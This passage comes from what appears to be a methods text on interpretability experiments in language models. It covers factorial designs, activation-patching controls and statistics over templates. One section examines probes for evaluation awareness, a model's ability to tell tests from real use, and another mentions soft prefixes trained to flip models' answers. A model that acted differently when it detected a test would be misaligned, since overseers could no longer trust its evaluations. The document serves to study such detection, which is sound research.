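using the probability of a complete answer phrase for each verdict. They counted the model as committed from the first token where $\delta$ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, provided the preference didn't reverse before the verdict.

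The model committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict on average, but only 3.5 to 14 tokens before it in a stricter replication. The line before the verdict contains the word "even" or "odd", which settles the answer, and it ends only a few tokens before the verdict. If the stricter replication kept that line, a lead of 3.5 tokens could just mean that the model committed once it had written the parity.

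To separate the answer from the cursor, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to split each state into two sets of eight numbers, one to predict $\delta$ and the other to predict the position in the template. On new examples, the answer set correlated with $\delta$ at 0.79 to 0.94, depending on the prompts and layers. But the position set also correlated with $\delta$, at 0.40 to 0.72, so the separation was far from complete.

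Shuffling the training labels removed the intended difference between the sets, which shows that the network had learned from real information in the states. This result doesn't show that the model itself separates the answer from the position, because the experimenters trained the two sets to differ in this way. The split was also less stable with only one template. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that the answer signal isn't purely a cursor signal.

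A simpler comparison supports that claim. $\delta$ varied widely between problems at the same point in the template, which position alone can't explain. An experimenter can build in this comparison by training a separate probe at each position, as Kudo and colleagues did. Each probe's training examples then all come from the same place in the template, so the probe can't use position to tell the answers apart.

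## How do factorial designs separate format from computation?

The original comparison of the France and Colosseum questions tested only two of the four combinations of steps and ending. A factorial design tests all four, which lets researchers estimate how much of the gap comes from each factor.

### Four prompts instead of two

It helps to start with two questions that have the same answer. "What is the capital of Italy?" takes one step and "What is the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands?" takes two, but the answer to both is "Rome", so the answer's length and familiarity can't cause a difference. Suppose an experimenter writes many such pairs, runs each question with and without "Answer:", and averages the readout layers. The numbers below are invented.

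| | One step | Two steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Answer:" | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Without "Answer:" | 22 | 24 | 2 |
| Difference | 6 | 6 | |

In the full table, the prefixed one-step question and the unprefixed two-step question differ by 8 layers, of which 2 are due to the extra step and 6 to the missing prefix. Someone who compared only these two conditions might attribute all 8 layers to the extra step.

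The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factor. With $L$ for the readout layer, subscripts 1 and 2 for the number of steps, and P and N for prefix and no prefix,

$$\text{task effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(L_{2P} - L_{1P}) + (L_{2N} - L_{1N})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 2) = 2,$$

$$\text{format effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(L_{1N} - L_{1P}) + (L_{2N} - L_{2P})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 6) = 6.$$

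The interaction is the difference between the two task effects:

$$\text{interaction} = (L_{2N} - L_{1N}) - (L_{2P} - L_{1P}) = 2 - 2 = 0.$$

The two main effects always add up to $L_{2N} - L_{1P}$, the gap in the two-prompt comparison. A gap of 8 layers could therefore come from effects of 2 and 6, 7 and 1, or −1 and 9.

### What an interaction means

Now suppose that without the prefix, the model reads out the answer to the two-step question at layer 27 instead of 24. The extra step then delays readout by 2 layers with the prefix and 5 without it, so the interaction is 3 layers. The main effect of the task is the average, 3.5 layers, which matches neither delay, so it is better to report the 2 and the 5 separately.

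A simpler process could produce the same numbers without the model needing more layers to combine two facts when the prefix is missing. Suppose the logit of "Rome" is 0 after layer 12 and then, with or without the prefix, rises by 1 per layer for the one-step question and by 2/3 per layer for the two-step question. "Rome" counts as read out when its logit reaches that of its strongest competitor. The competitor's logit is 4 with the prefix and 10 without it, because "The" is then a likely opening. The one-step answer is therefore read out at layer 16 with the prefix and layer 22 without it, and the two-step answer at layers 18 and 27.

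In this example the ending changes only the competitor's logit, and the logit for "Rome" rises in the same way under both endings. The interaction arises because a logit that rises more slowly needs more layers to cover the same extra distance. Plotting the two logits separately, as with "Apple" and "Google", would show this.

In some experiments the interaction is so strong that an effect reverses. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) crosses the language of the prompt with the language of the response and reports the average number of words that five models wrote:

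| | English response | Norwegian response |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 | 344.6 |

English responses were 224 words longer than Norwegian ones after an English prompt, but 76 words shorter after a Norwegian prompt. The study reports "main effects" of −224 words for a Norwegian response and −160 for a Norwegian prompt. These match the differences from the all-English cell, which statistical software often reports when a model includes an interaction. Averaged over the other factor, the effects are only −74 and −9 words. In the layer 27 example, the same software would report a task effect of 2 or 5 layers, depending on which ending it used as the baseline.

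### Is it a test, or does it only look like one?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from requests that people make to chatbots. But benchmark questions also have a characteristic layout, such as lettered options, so the probe could be detecting that. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* crosses the two factors:

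| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Chatbot requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual layout | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | Original chatbot requests |

The chatbot requests came from the ShareGPT collection and were typically less than half as long as the benchmark questions. The experimenter therefore sampled them to match the benchmark questions' lengths, which left 1,076 of each. For the rewritten cell, a language model first sorted the requests by the benchmark they could fit. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the suitable ones, for example as questions with four options, with instructions not to mark the right option or mention a test.

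The experimenter trained linear probes on the last token's state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A standard probe learned from only the benchmark questions and the original requests, where layout and context always agree. A paired probe learned from all four cells. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | Rewritten requests | Original requests |
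|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

For the standard probe, the main effect of layout is 97 percentage points and that of context is 2. For the paired probe, the effect of layout is 3 points and that of context is 96. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the standard probe, so formality doesn't explain its errors.

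The results barely changed with depth. At every layer reported, from 8 to 31, the standard probe misclassified 94 to 95% of the rewritten requests and the paired probe misclassified 5 to 7%. The two probes had apparently learned different things, and the gap between them was already present at layer 8, the shallowest layer tested.

This is strong evidence that the standard probe relied on layout, but weaker evidence that the paired probe learned to recognise evaluation. Each cell has its own source or method of construction, and the paired probe's test prompts came from the same four cells as its training prompts. The probe could therefore have learned what each kind of text looks like without learning to recognise tests in general. It also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although researchers wrote these harmful requests to test models.

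In the rewritten cell, the label records where a request came from, but the model receives only the rewritten text. A person might reasonably call a chatbot request rewritten as a four-option question a test question too. Rewriting can also leave traces. Some early rewrites contained answers or a filled-in "Answer:" field, and the standard probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After the experimenter removed these traces, the figure rose to 94 to 95%. The dialogue lines are also hard to label. The opening line of a conversation may not contain any task, so it is hard to say that the standard probe was wrong to classify it as casual chat.

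Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four cells to test whether the models themselves could classify the prompts. Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.68 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.51 on the crossed prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.64 to 0.49. The best of 32 runs reached 0.62. The paired probe may have succeeded because the models encode the context without using it, or because the probe learned to recognise the sources.

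Another way to build the cells is to start from a shared task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. Each pair frames the same task once as a user's request and once as a test, which avoids comparing different sources. However, the test framing can mention a benchmark explicitly, so the probe might still rely on particular words. Leaving out one wording at a time can check for this.

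### Separating factors with transplanted states

Some factors are hard to separate by rewriting a prompt because they concern what the model holds at an intermediate layer. At such a layer, the final position of the Colosseum question might hold the intermediate fact, "Italy", or already the answer, "Rome". If the prompt lists the facts, the position might hold a pointer to the line that contains the answer. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) separated these possibilities by moving states between prompts.

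Each of their prompts lists 17 facts and asks a two-step question. In their illustration, the donor prompt asks where the ball is. The ball belongs to Alice, and row 14 of the list says that Alice is in the office. The recipient prompt asks about a pen and places the people differently. They copied the donor's final-position state into the recipient run at one layer and observed which place gained:

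| What the state carries | Place that gains |
|---|---|
| The donor's answer | Office |
| The intermediate fact, or key: Alice | Garden, where the recipient puts Alice |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen, which is in the recipient's row 14 |

A fourth place, the hall, serves as a reference because none of the three possibilities predicts it. With $\Delta\ell$ for the change in a place's logit after the transplant, the key effect and the position effect are

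$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}), \qquad \pi = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}).$$

Subtracting the hall's change removes any boost that the transplant gives to all places.

The factorial design crosses three keys with three rows. In three of the nine combinations, the key and the row predict the same place, so Kale and colleagues used only the other six. With 200 generated stories, this gave 1,200 test cases. Each candidate answer took each role in turn, so a general preference for one answer could not be mistaken for an effect of the key. The measurements below used arbitrary letter codes and numbers in place of people and places.

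They called a state key-dominant if $\kappa$ was reliably positive and reliably larger than $\pi$. They called it balanced if $\kappa$ and $\pi$ were both reliably positive and the 90% interval for their difference lay within 0.30 logits of zero.

| Model | State entering layer | $\kappa$ | $\pi$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | 40 | 1.13 | 0.36 | Key-dominant |
| Granite-H | 35 | 1.07 | 0.25 | Key-dominant |
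| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 0.86 | 0.87 | Balanced |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | −0.63 | 0.02 | Neither |

Nemotron-H and Granite-H are hybrid models. Most of their layers that combine information across tokens are recurrent, meaning they keep a running memory of the text, and only four use attention. In the balanced state of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, the row mattered as much as the key. If Alice had been in the same row in both prompts, an experimenter could have attributed the whole effect to the key.

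In Nemotron-H, which has 52 layers, the state was key-dominant at most layers from 29 to 40, and the donor's answer became dominant after layer 40. As with request-patching, a score based only on the donor's answer would have largely missed the earlier stage. The same approach could show whether the final position holds "Italy" before "Rome", although a model has to recall those facts instead of finding them in the prompt.

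Kale and colleagues also tested whether their result depended on the prompt's layout. The original prompt listed facts in the form "Key … -> Value …" and ended in "Answer:". The new prompt used a colon between the two codes, added the header "Mappings:", changed the question and ended in "Result:". Before running the test, they predicted that the state entering layer 40 of Nemotron-H would stay key-dominant. It did, with a key effect of 0.81 and a position effect of 0.31. Predicting this in advance matters because, with dozens of layers to choose from, it is easy to find one afterwards that seems to confirm a result.

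But this test covered only two neighbouring layers, so it can't show whether the peak moved. It also changed several parts of the prompt at once and kept an ending that leads into the answer. A broader comparison replaced the codes with sentences such as "Alice's friend is Bob." For each of the eleven models tested on both versions, the donor's answer gained most at the same layer in both. This is good evidence that the measurement is stable across some large changes in layout. Both versions measured the answer at the point where the model was due to give it, so they don't show what would happen after a bare question mark.

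### Factors that cannot vary alone

Removing "Answer:" changes the prompt's length, its final position and the likely next token at once, so the 6-layer format effect in the invented example combines all three changes. Adding more questions would make the estimate of the combined effect more precise but wouldn't separate the effects of the three changes.

An experimenter can separate some of these confounds. A neutral suffix with the same number of tokens as the prefix would control for length. But if a suffix stops the answer from coming next, it also changes what the last layers have to predict, even if it otherwise matches "Answer:".

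One solution is to choose a different factor, comparing "Answer:" with "The capital is" and measuring at the end of each, where "Rome" should come next. Any remaining difference would be an effect of how the prompt leads into the answer. This comparison is cleaner, but it no longer shows what the model does at a bare question mark.

Transplants make some other combinations possible. Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model on one prompt and inserted the final-position state from another. They point out that this differs from running the second prompt, because the surrounding context still comes from the first. The state and the context are therefore two factors with four combinations:

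| | Context from prompt A | Context from prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Final state from A | Ordinary run of A | Transplant |
| Final state from B | Transplant | Ordinary run of B |

Cheng and Kriegeskorte made transplants in only one direction. Transplanting in both directions would help show whether the effect of a command word depends on the final state, the rest of the prompt, or their combination. The two transplant cells need their own controls because each pairs a final state with a context that would not normally produce it.

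Their prompt pairs also leave out one combination of changes. Some pairs changed the attribute in question from the topic of a text to its emotion, and others changed an open question about emotion into a yes/no question about joy. No pair made both changes by going from an open question about topic to a yes/no question about emotion, so we can't tell from the study how the two changes interact.

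Even a complete factorial design doesn't show whether a format effect comes from the measurement or from a real difference in routing. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, provide evidence that routing can differ between templates. For each of 1,000 prompts, they searched for the connections that GPT-2 small relies on to match a verb to its subject, as in "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". The templates fell into two groups, and the important connections overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Different templates also produced different circuits on two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

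Some variation is expected, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that small changes to inputs or settings can give very different circuits. But chance alone would not produce high overlap within groups and almost none between them. If templates use different routes, averaging their readout layers can be misleading. For example, if half the templates have their readout at layer 14 and half at layer 22, the average is layer 18, where none of them do.

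### How many questions and how many templates?

An experiment with 50 pairs of questions, four cells and ten templates averages over 2,000 combinations of question and prompt but covers only 50 pairs of facts. Runs about the Colosseum resemble one another because they share facts, so treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. The experimenter should compute the task effect, format effect and interaction for each pair, then resample whole pairs with all their runs. Kale and colleagues did the equivalent by resampling their 200 stories instead of the 1,200 test cases.

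Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, faced the same problem when patching information about demographic groups in Mistral-7B. Each type of group had 12 donor-recipient pairs with 20 survey questions each, for 240 patches in total, but Robbani tested significance on the 12 pairs. If patching has no effect, each pair's average result is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore computes the overall effect for all 4,096 ways of flipping the 12 signs and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed effect.

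Templates need the same treatment as questions. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates it with two experimenters who compare nouns with verbs using different sets of words and get opposite results, both statistically significant. Their tests account for variation between participants but not between words. An experimenter who uses one template with "Answer:" and one without makes the same mistake. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of interest together with random variation between items.

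Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives formulas for how much each source of variation contributes to the error. For $N$ questions and $V$ templates, a simplified version is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{templates}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{combinations}}}{NV}.$$

Suppose the number of layers the extra step adds has a standard deviation of 4 between questions and 1 between templates, ignoring the last term. These numbers are also invented.

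| Questions | Templates | Standard error, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.51 |

Using ten times as many templates halves the standard error, but using ten times as many questions barely reduces it. With 1,000 questions and one template, a calculation that ignored variation between templates would give a standard error of 0.13 layers, about an eighth of the true standard error.

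The number of templates an experiment needs depends on how much results vary between them. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3% across four wordings, and terms involving the prompt explained 2.7% of the variance. Readout layers may vary more than accuracy does, so it is sensible to run a small pilot first. Messing recommends treating a change in output format, or from a direct answer to step-by-step reasoning, as a separate factor, since it may change what the experiment measures. An experiment can therefore treat "Answer:" and "Result:" as two samples of one kind of ending, but "Let's think step by step" belongs in a different cell of the design.

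Each added factor multiplies the number of prompts, so three factors with three levels each have 27 combinations. Kale and colleagues varied the donor's key, answer and row but used only nine combinations per story, chosen so that every pair of levels from any two factors occurred once. In a design like this, an interaction between two factors can look like an effect of the third. This makes a reduced design risky when the main interest is how format and task interact.

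### Picking a layer and running out of layers

Choosing the best-scoring layer and reporting its score on the same data exaggerates the result. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in networks trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the reported score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the output only because the experimenters had chosen that layer on the test data.

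*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that a deeper model has more candidates, and so more chances of a lucky high score. Robbani compared the distances between demographic groups inside the model with differences in their survey answers. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best of 1,024 attention heads could still reach correlations of about 0.34 to 0.46 by chance.

A permutation test can account for the search over layers. After each shuffle or sign flip, the experimenter records the largest effect at any layer, and the real maximum has to exceed almost all of these. Robbani used this test for patches at all 32 layers. The experimenter can also choose the location on some templates and score it on a different one. In the two-by-two design, the experimenter should also fix the criterion for the readout layer in advance. Using the same rule in every cell isn't always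 enough, because a noisier cell is more likely to cross a threshold at an early layer by chance.

The limited number of layers can also create a false interaction. Suppose a 32-layer model with the prefix reads out the answer at layer 20 for a one-step question and layer 25 for a two-step question. Without the prefix, it reads out the one-step answer at layer 29. If the effects simply added up, the two-step question without the prefix would need layer 34. The experimenter can record at most 32, so the extra step seems to add 3 layers instead of 5. This produces an interaction of −2 only because the model has no more layers.

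Excluding runs where the answer never appears can cause a similar error, since those runs probably involve the hardest questions. It is better to report their share in each cell and treat their readout layer as unknown but beyond the last layer. If one cell has many such runs, the experiment can't measure the interaction well. Easier questions would leave more layers in which a delay could appear.

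### When the next sample breaks the rule

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, shows how easily a factor can seem general in a small sample. Zúñiga gives a model two tokens, appends its most likely next token, drops the oldest token, and repeats. Starting from 96 random pairs, Zúñiga measures how often the sequence settles on one repeated token, with and without a fixed prefix in front of the two tokens.

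One nine-token prefix raised this share from 0.21 to 0.98 in Falcon3-1B and from 0.33 to 1.00 in Minerva-3B. In four other models, where the share started between 0.43 and 0.57, the same prefix lowered it to below 0.02. The starting share alone does not determine whether a prefix raises or lowers it, since a second prefix raised the share from 0.51 to 0.98 in Qwen1.5-1.8B, one of those four models.

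Vera Zúñiga proposed several rules and withdrew each one after adding models or texts:

| Proposed rule | What contradicted it |
|---|---|
| Prefixes always lower the share, as they did in 18 of 18 conditions with two models | Seven more models, two of which moved in both directions |
| No text raises the share in two models | A larger set of texts |
| Only certain models can move in both directions | More kinds of text |
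| Instruction-tuned models resist an increase | One more text, the header of a C program, which raised Gemma 2 2B from 0.71 to 0.92 |

Combining results across models can hide the same problem. In the combined results for three models, text with a lot of markup raised the share in 7 of 18 cases, and ordinary prose raised it in 3 of 18. This difference came from two of the models, and the third showed the reverse, so the combined results don't support a general rule.

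This experiment doesn't measure readout layers, and random pairs of tokens are unusual input. In four of six models, the repeated-token pattern disappeared completely when the model could see the last 16 tokens. Still, a factorial experiment on readout layers can fail in the same way if it uses two endings and one model. The model should be a factor too, with separate results for each model. Before adding an ending or a model, the experimenter can write down the expected task and format effects, so that the new data can contradict them.

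## What controls must an activation patch pass?

An experimenter copies the final-position state at layer 20 from a run of the Colosseum question into a run of the France question, and the model answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". The final position may already hold "Rome" at layer 20, but several other explanations would produce the same result, even with a sensible metric and a matched pair of prompts, and each needs its own control.

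| What else could explain the change | Control | What a patch that passes supports |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance changes the answer | Zero vectors, unrelated donors, random changes of equal size | The donor's state at this layer contains something specific |
| The code has an error | Replace a state with itself | The effect isn't a side effect of the patching code |
| The experimenter picked the best of many layers | Choose the layer on separate data | The effect at this layer holds for new questions |
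| Hardly any computation remains after the patch | Boost the answer's score directly, or patch the other positions | The state at this layer holds more than the next word |
| The state carries an instruction or a place in the template | Donors that differ in one of these at a time | The state holds the answer itself |

### Would any disturbance have done it?

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran two of the simplest controls. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "fright", and replaced the state at that word with the state from a run where the line ended in "fear". At the best layer, the second line then rhymed with "fear" 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. For the controls, they inserted a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the rate was close to zero at every layer.

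This is good evidence that the patch transfers the rhyme, but the controls were easy to pass, because a damaged run is unlikely to rhyme with "fear" by chance. The same controls matter much more on a yes/no question, where a disturbance that leaves the model guessing would produce the donor's answer about half the time.

Ma and Rui ran both baselines at the last word of the line, but their main claim concerns the line break after it. Probes on the line break could recover the coming rhyme in large models from all three families they tested, but patching it changed the rhyme substantially in only one of 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. In that model, patching the last word stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Its effect peaked at 63%, averaged over five prompt pairs whose results ranged from 40% to 90%. As a control, they passed the donor's rhyme to the line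 break through random attention heads, which gave 0%, compared with 57% through five selected heads.

A vector of zeros is also an odd replacement, because the model never produces such a state. A fairer test keeps the size of the change that the real patch makes and randomises its direction. With $h_r$ for the recipient's state, $h_d$ for the donor's and $g$ for a random vector, the control state is

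$$h_{\text{control}} = h_r + \lVert h_d - h_r \rVert \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

*RouteVerify* (2026), a study of how models check the steps of a solution, uses a random direction as a control. A patch can beat this control fairly easily, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to anything the model reads. A state from another real prompt is a harder test. *RouteVerify* also patches in states from other problems, preferring those with the same type of error at a similar point in the solution. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which tests whether a definition in the prompt can override a word's usual meaning, uses the state from another item's definition as a control. The state from the matching definition beat the highest of these control scores in every model.

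The most informative control donor differs from the recipient in everything except the property under study. When *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* changed the sentence in one solved example to one of the opposite class, the correct label's log-probability lead fell by 2.87. Using a different sentence of the same class and length changed the lead by only 0.08, and no patch from the prompt with that sentence changed it by more than 0.06. The sentence therefore affects the answer almost entirely through its class.

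### Is the code patching the right place?

Replacing a state with itself should change nothing. If the answer changes, the code has altered the state while saving or inserting it, for example by rounding. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) runs 38 patches in each place it tests: one real patch, one for a different operation, 32 random patches of exactly matching size, and four that should do nothing.

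A self-patch can't detect a wrong layer number. If the code saves and inserts states at layer 19 but labels them layer 20, every self-patch passes and the reported readout layer is off by one. To detect this error, the experimenter needs a patch with a predictable nonzero result. The simplest is a patch after the last layer, which must give a recovery score of exactly 1 at the final position and 0 at every other position.

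*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* proves that another patch must succeed in any transformer. The two prompts differ only at certain tokens, and at every layer the patch replaces what attention reads at those tokens with the donor's version. All other positions start from the same words as in the donor run and read the same information at the first layer, so they end that layer in the donor's states. The same argument applies to each later layer. Because the patch succeeds even in an untrained model with random weights, a perfect score confirms that the code works but is no evidence about where the model stores the answer.

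The architecture can also guarantee that a patch has no effect. In Gemma-4-E4B, the last 18 of the 42 layers reuse the attention keys and values of earlier layers, as You, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. From layer 23 onward, later layers don't use the states at non-final positions, so patching those states changes nothing, whatever they contain. On a patching curve, the resulting drop could easily be mistaken for the answer moving to the final position at that depth.

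### Did the experimenter choose the layer after seeing the results?

You et al. studied whether models ask an expert for help when the prompt states a cost for doing so. They patched between versions of the same question that differed in the cost or its wording. On 128 questions, they scanned eight layers at three positions, then selected one layer at the number that states the cost and one at the final position. They tested only those two sites on 512 questions from a different dataset. They also subtracted the effect of random changes of equal size, and required that inserting the cost and removing it each move the decision in the expected direction.

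Eighteen of the 36 comparisons in three models passed. For example, the wording of the cost had a reproducible effect at the final position in all three models, but not at the number.

This procedure confirms that a chosen layer works, but the readout layer is meant to be the first layer that works. If a rule selects layer 20 on one set of questions, researchers should therefore check on a second set that layer 20 works and that layer 19 does not.

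### Why does a late patch at the final position prove so little?

The result of a patch at the final position just before the last layer is almost as predictable as that of a patch after it. The recipient's prompt can influence the answer only through what the remaining layers add, so a patch at layer 31 of 32 fails only if the one remaining layer reverses the donor's prediction. A successful patch there adds little to what the donor run already showed, that the model was about to output "Rome".

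A last-layer edit can change very little, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They averaged the final-position states for requests that need a particular software tool, and added the difference between two tools' averages to the last layer. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56 to 78% of pairs. But it never switched a call from "get_weather" to "get_news", because the edit affects only the next token and both names begin with the token "get". After writing "get", the model continues from the unedited prompt and writes "weather".

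Wu and colleagues built a second direction from the output layer's weights for the tool names to find where the states contain more than the next word. This direction only raises the target name's score. At the last layer, the second direction worked at least as well as the original. In the middle layers of the three models they examined in depth, the original switched more calls. The Colosseum patch could be tested the same way. If directly boosting "Rome" at layer 28 does as much as the donor's state, the patch adds little to what the model's output already shows.

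*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) pairs the final-position patch with its complement, which replaces the states at every position except the last. It uses addition problems that the model solves correctly, and counts a patch as successful only if the model outputs exactly the donor's sum. The architecture again largely determines both curves at the first and last layers, so the informative results are in the middle layers. If the complement already fails at layer 20 of 32, then twelve more layers of attention to the donor's numbers can't change the answer. Compared with a successful final-position patch near the top, this would be much stronger evidence that the final position has what it needs by layer 20.

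### What does restoring the whole prompt show about location?

It isn't obvious which late layers to exclude when patching at the final position. You et al. excluded the last tenth of the layers, while Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, excluded only the last layer. Chen's results suggest that any fixed cutoff is a rough guide.

Chen trained soft prefixes, which are short series of vectors that go in front of a prompt in place of words. Their purpose was to make models reverse correct answers to logic problems, such as whether an argument is valid. For cases where the answer did flip, Chen copied states from the run without the prefix into the run with it, and measured the share of the prefix's effect that each patch removed. These are the results about seven eighths of the way up the stack:

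| Model | All prompt tokens | Answer token only | Logic problem only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In two of the three models, restoring the state at the final position, which is the answer token, removed at most 5% of the effect even at this depth, so the few remaining layers must have brought the prefix's influence back from other positions. The answer was not yet settled at the final position, and a readout layer defined by this patch would lie in the last eighth of the stack. That result depends on the run receiving the patch as well as the run supplying it. The same state might have determined the answer in a run where nothing else in the prompt favoured the opposite answer.

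The later layers could have read the influence from the prefix itself or from prompt tokens that already carried it. Restoring all prompt tokens leaves the prefix in place but removes about three quarters or more of its effect, so most of the influence seems to come through the prompt tokens. Chen did not separately patch the instruction, the answer cue, or the text that assigns meanings to the answer labels, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters. The zeros for the logic problem don't rule out its tokens either. If the instruction and the problem both carry the influence, restoring one still leaves the other, much as Rana's model could reread a ban from elsewhere in the prompt.

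The high scores for all prompt tokens are less informative than they look, because this patch is fairly close to one that must succeed. If the later layers also couldn't read the prefix, the run would have to return to its original answer. The main finding about location is that the scores for the answer token are low.

### How can a patch cross from one template to another?

When two templates have different lengths, the experimenter has to decide which tokens correspond. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by patching only the last token. Matching tokens was simple in Chen's case because a prefix of eight vectors shifts every prompt token by eight places, so token 10 in the run without the prefix matches token 18 in the run with it.

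Rios-Sialer and colleagues used prompts in which amounts and dates took up different numbers of tokens. To match positions between two prompts, they used the shared section headings as anchors and interpolated between them. For example, if a section runs from token 10 to token 20 in the donor and from token 12 to token 27 in the recipient, donor token 14 is four tenths of the way through and maps to recipient token $12 + 0.4 \times 15 = 18$. But the two tokens may have different roles, such as a number in one prompt and a comma in the other. It is safer to match tokens by role, such as the country's name or the last token before the answer, and to leave unmatched tokens alone.

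Differences in tokenization can undermine even this. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the Qwen and Llama tokenizers encode the comma and line break as one token, while Gemma's splits them into two. The last word is therefore one token before the line break in Qwen and Llama, but two tokens before it in Gemma.

With the tokens matched, the experimenter can choose a donor that differs from the recipient in several ways, as in a design with crossed factors, and see which difference transfers. Suppose the donor prompt is "What is the currency of Italy? Answer:" and the recipient is "What is the capital of Japan?" with no answer prefix. The experimenter copies the donor's final state to the recipient's question mark:

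| Next word after the patch | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|
| "The" | Nothing that changes the reply |
| "Tokyo" | The donor's place in the template, where the answer comes next |
| "Yen" | The instruction to name a currency |
| "Rome" | The country |
| "Euro" | The finished answer |

The second outcome would be especially useful for studying answer prefixes. The donor's state contains nothing about Japan, so later layers would have to retrieve "Tokyo" from the rest of the recipient's prompt. That would show that "Answer:" changes how the model routes information, not only which word the lens ranks first.

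Existing studies isolate these factors one at a time. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* includes donors with the same rule but different tokens, so any effect that remains must come from something that doesn't depend on the tokens. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) compares donors that share a rule with donors that share an answer. It also includes a control direction that favours an answer and has the same size as the real patch. If a donor with the right answer but the wrong rule works just as well as the original donor, the experiment provides no evidence that the state carries the rule.

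### Do function vectors survive a change of template?

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested transfer between templates on a large scale. Nadaf made each function vector by averaging the final-position states over prompts with correct examples of a task and subtracting the average over prompts with incorrect ones, then added it to prompts without examples. The study covered twelve tasks, six models and eight templates per task, which gives 4,032 pairs of source and target templates. These are some of the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

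| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Capitals | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Most of the losses were small, and transfer between two templates of the same style, such as two questions, was no better than transfer between different styles. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry an abstract instruction. However, every template contained a word naming the task, such as "capital", so the vector may only have strengthened a request already in the prompt. Adding a vector from a different task would help test this. Nadaf also reported the best accuracy over all layers and strengths, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

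*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B clustered by prompt format instead of by concept, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a format. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two are compatible, because Nadaf found that the similarity of two vectors barely predicts whether one works in the other's template. A vector can apparently contain a lot of information about format and still work in other templates.

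Successful transfer doesn't identify a readout layer, because an instruction can be usefully inserted at an early layer where the answer may not exist yet. In Llama, the vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while patching recovered the most at layers 12 to 18 and answers appeared in the logit lens at layers 28 to 32.

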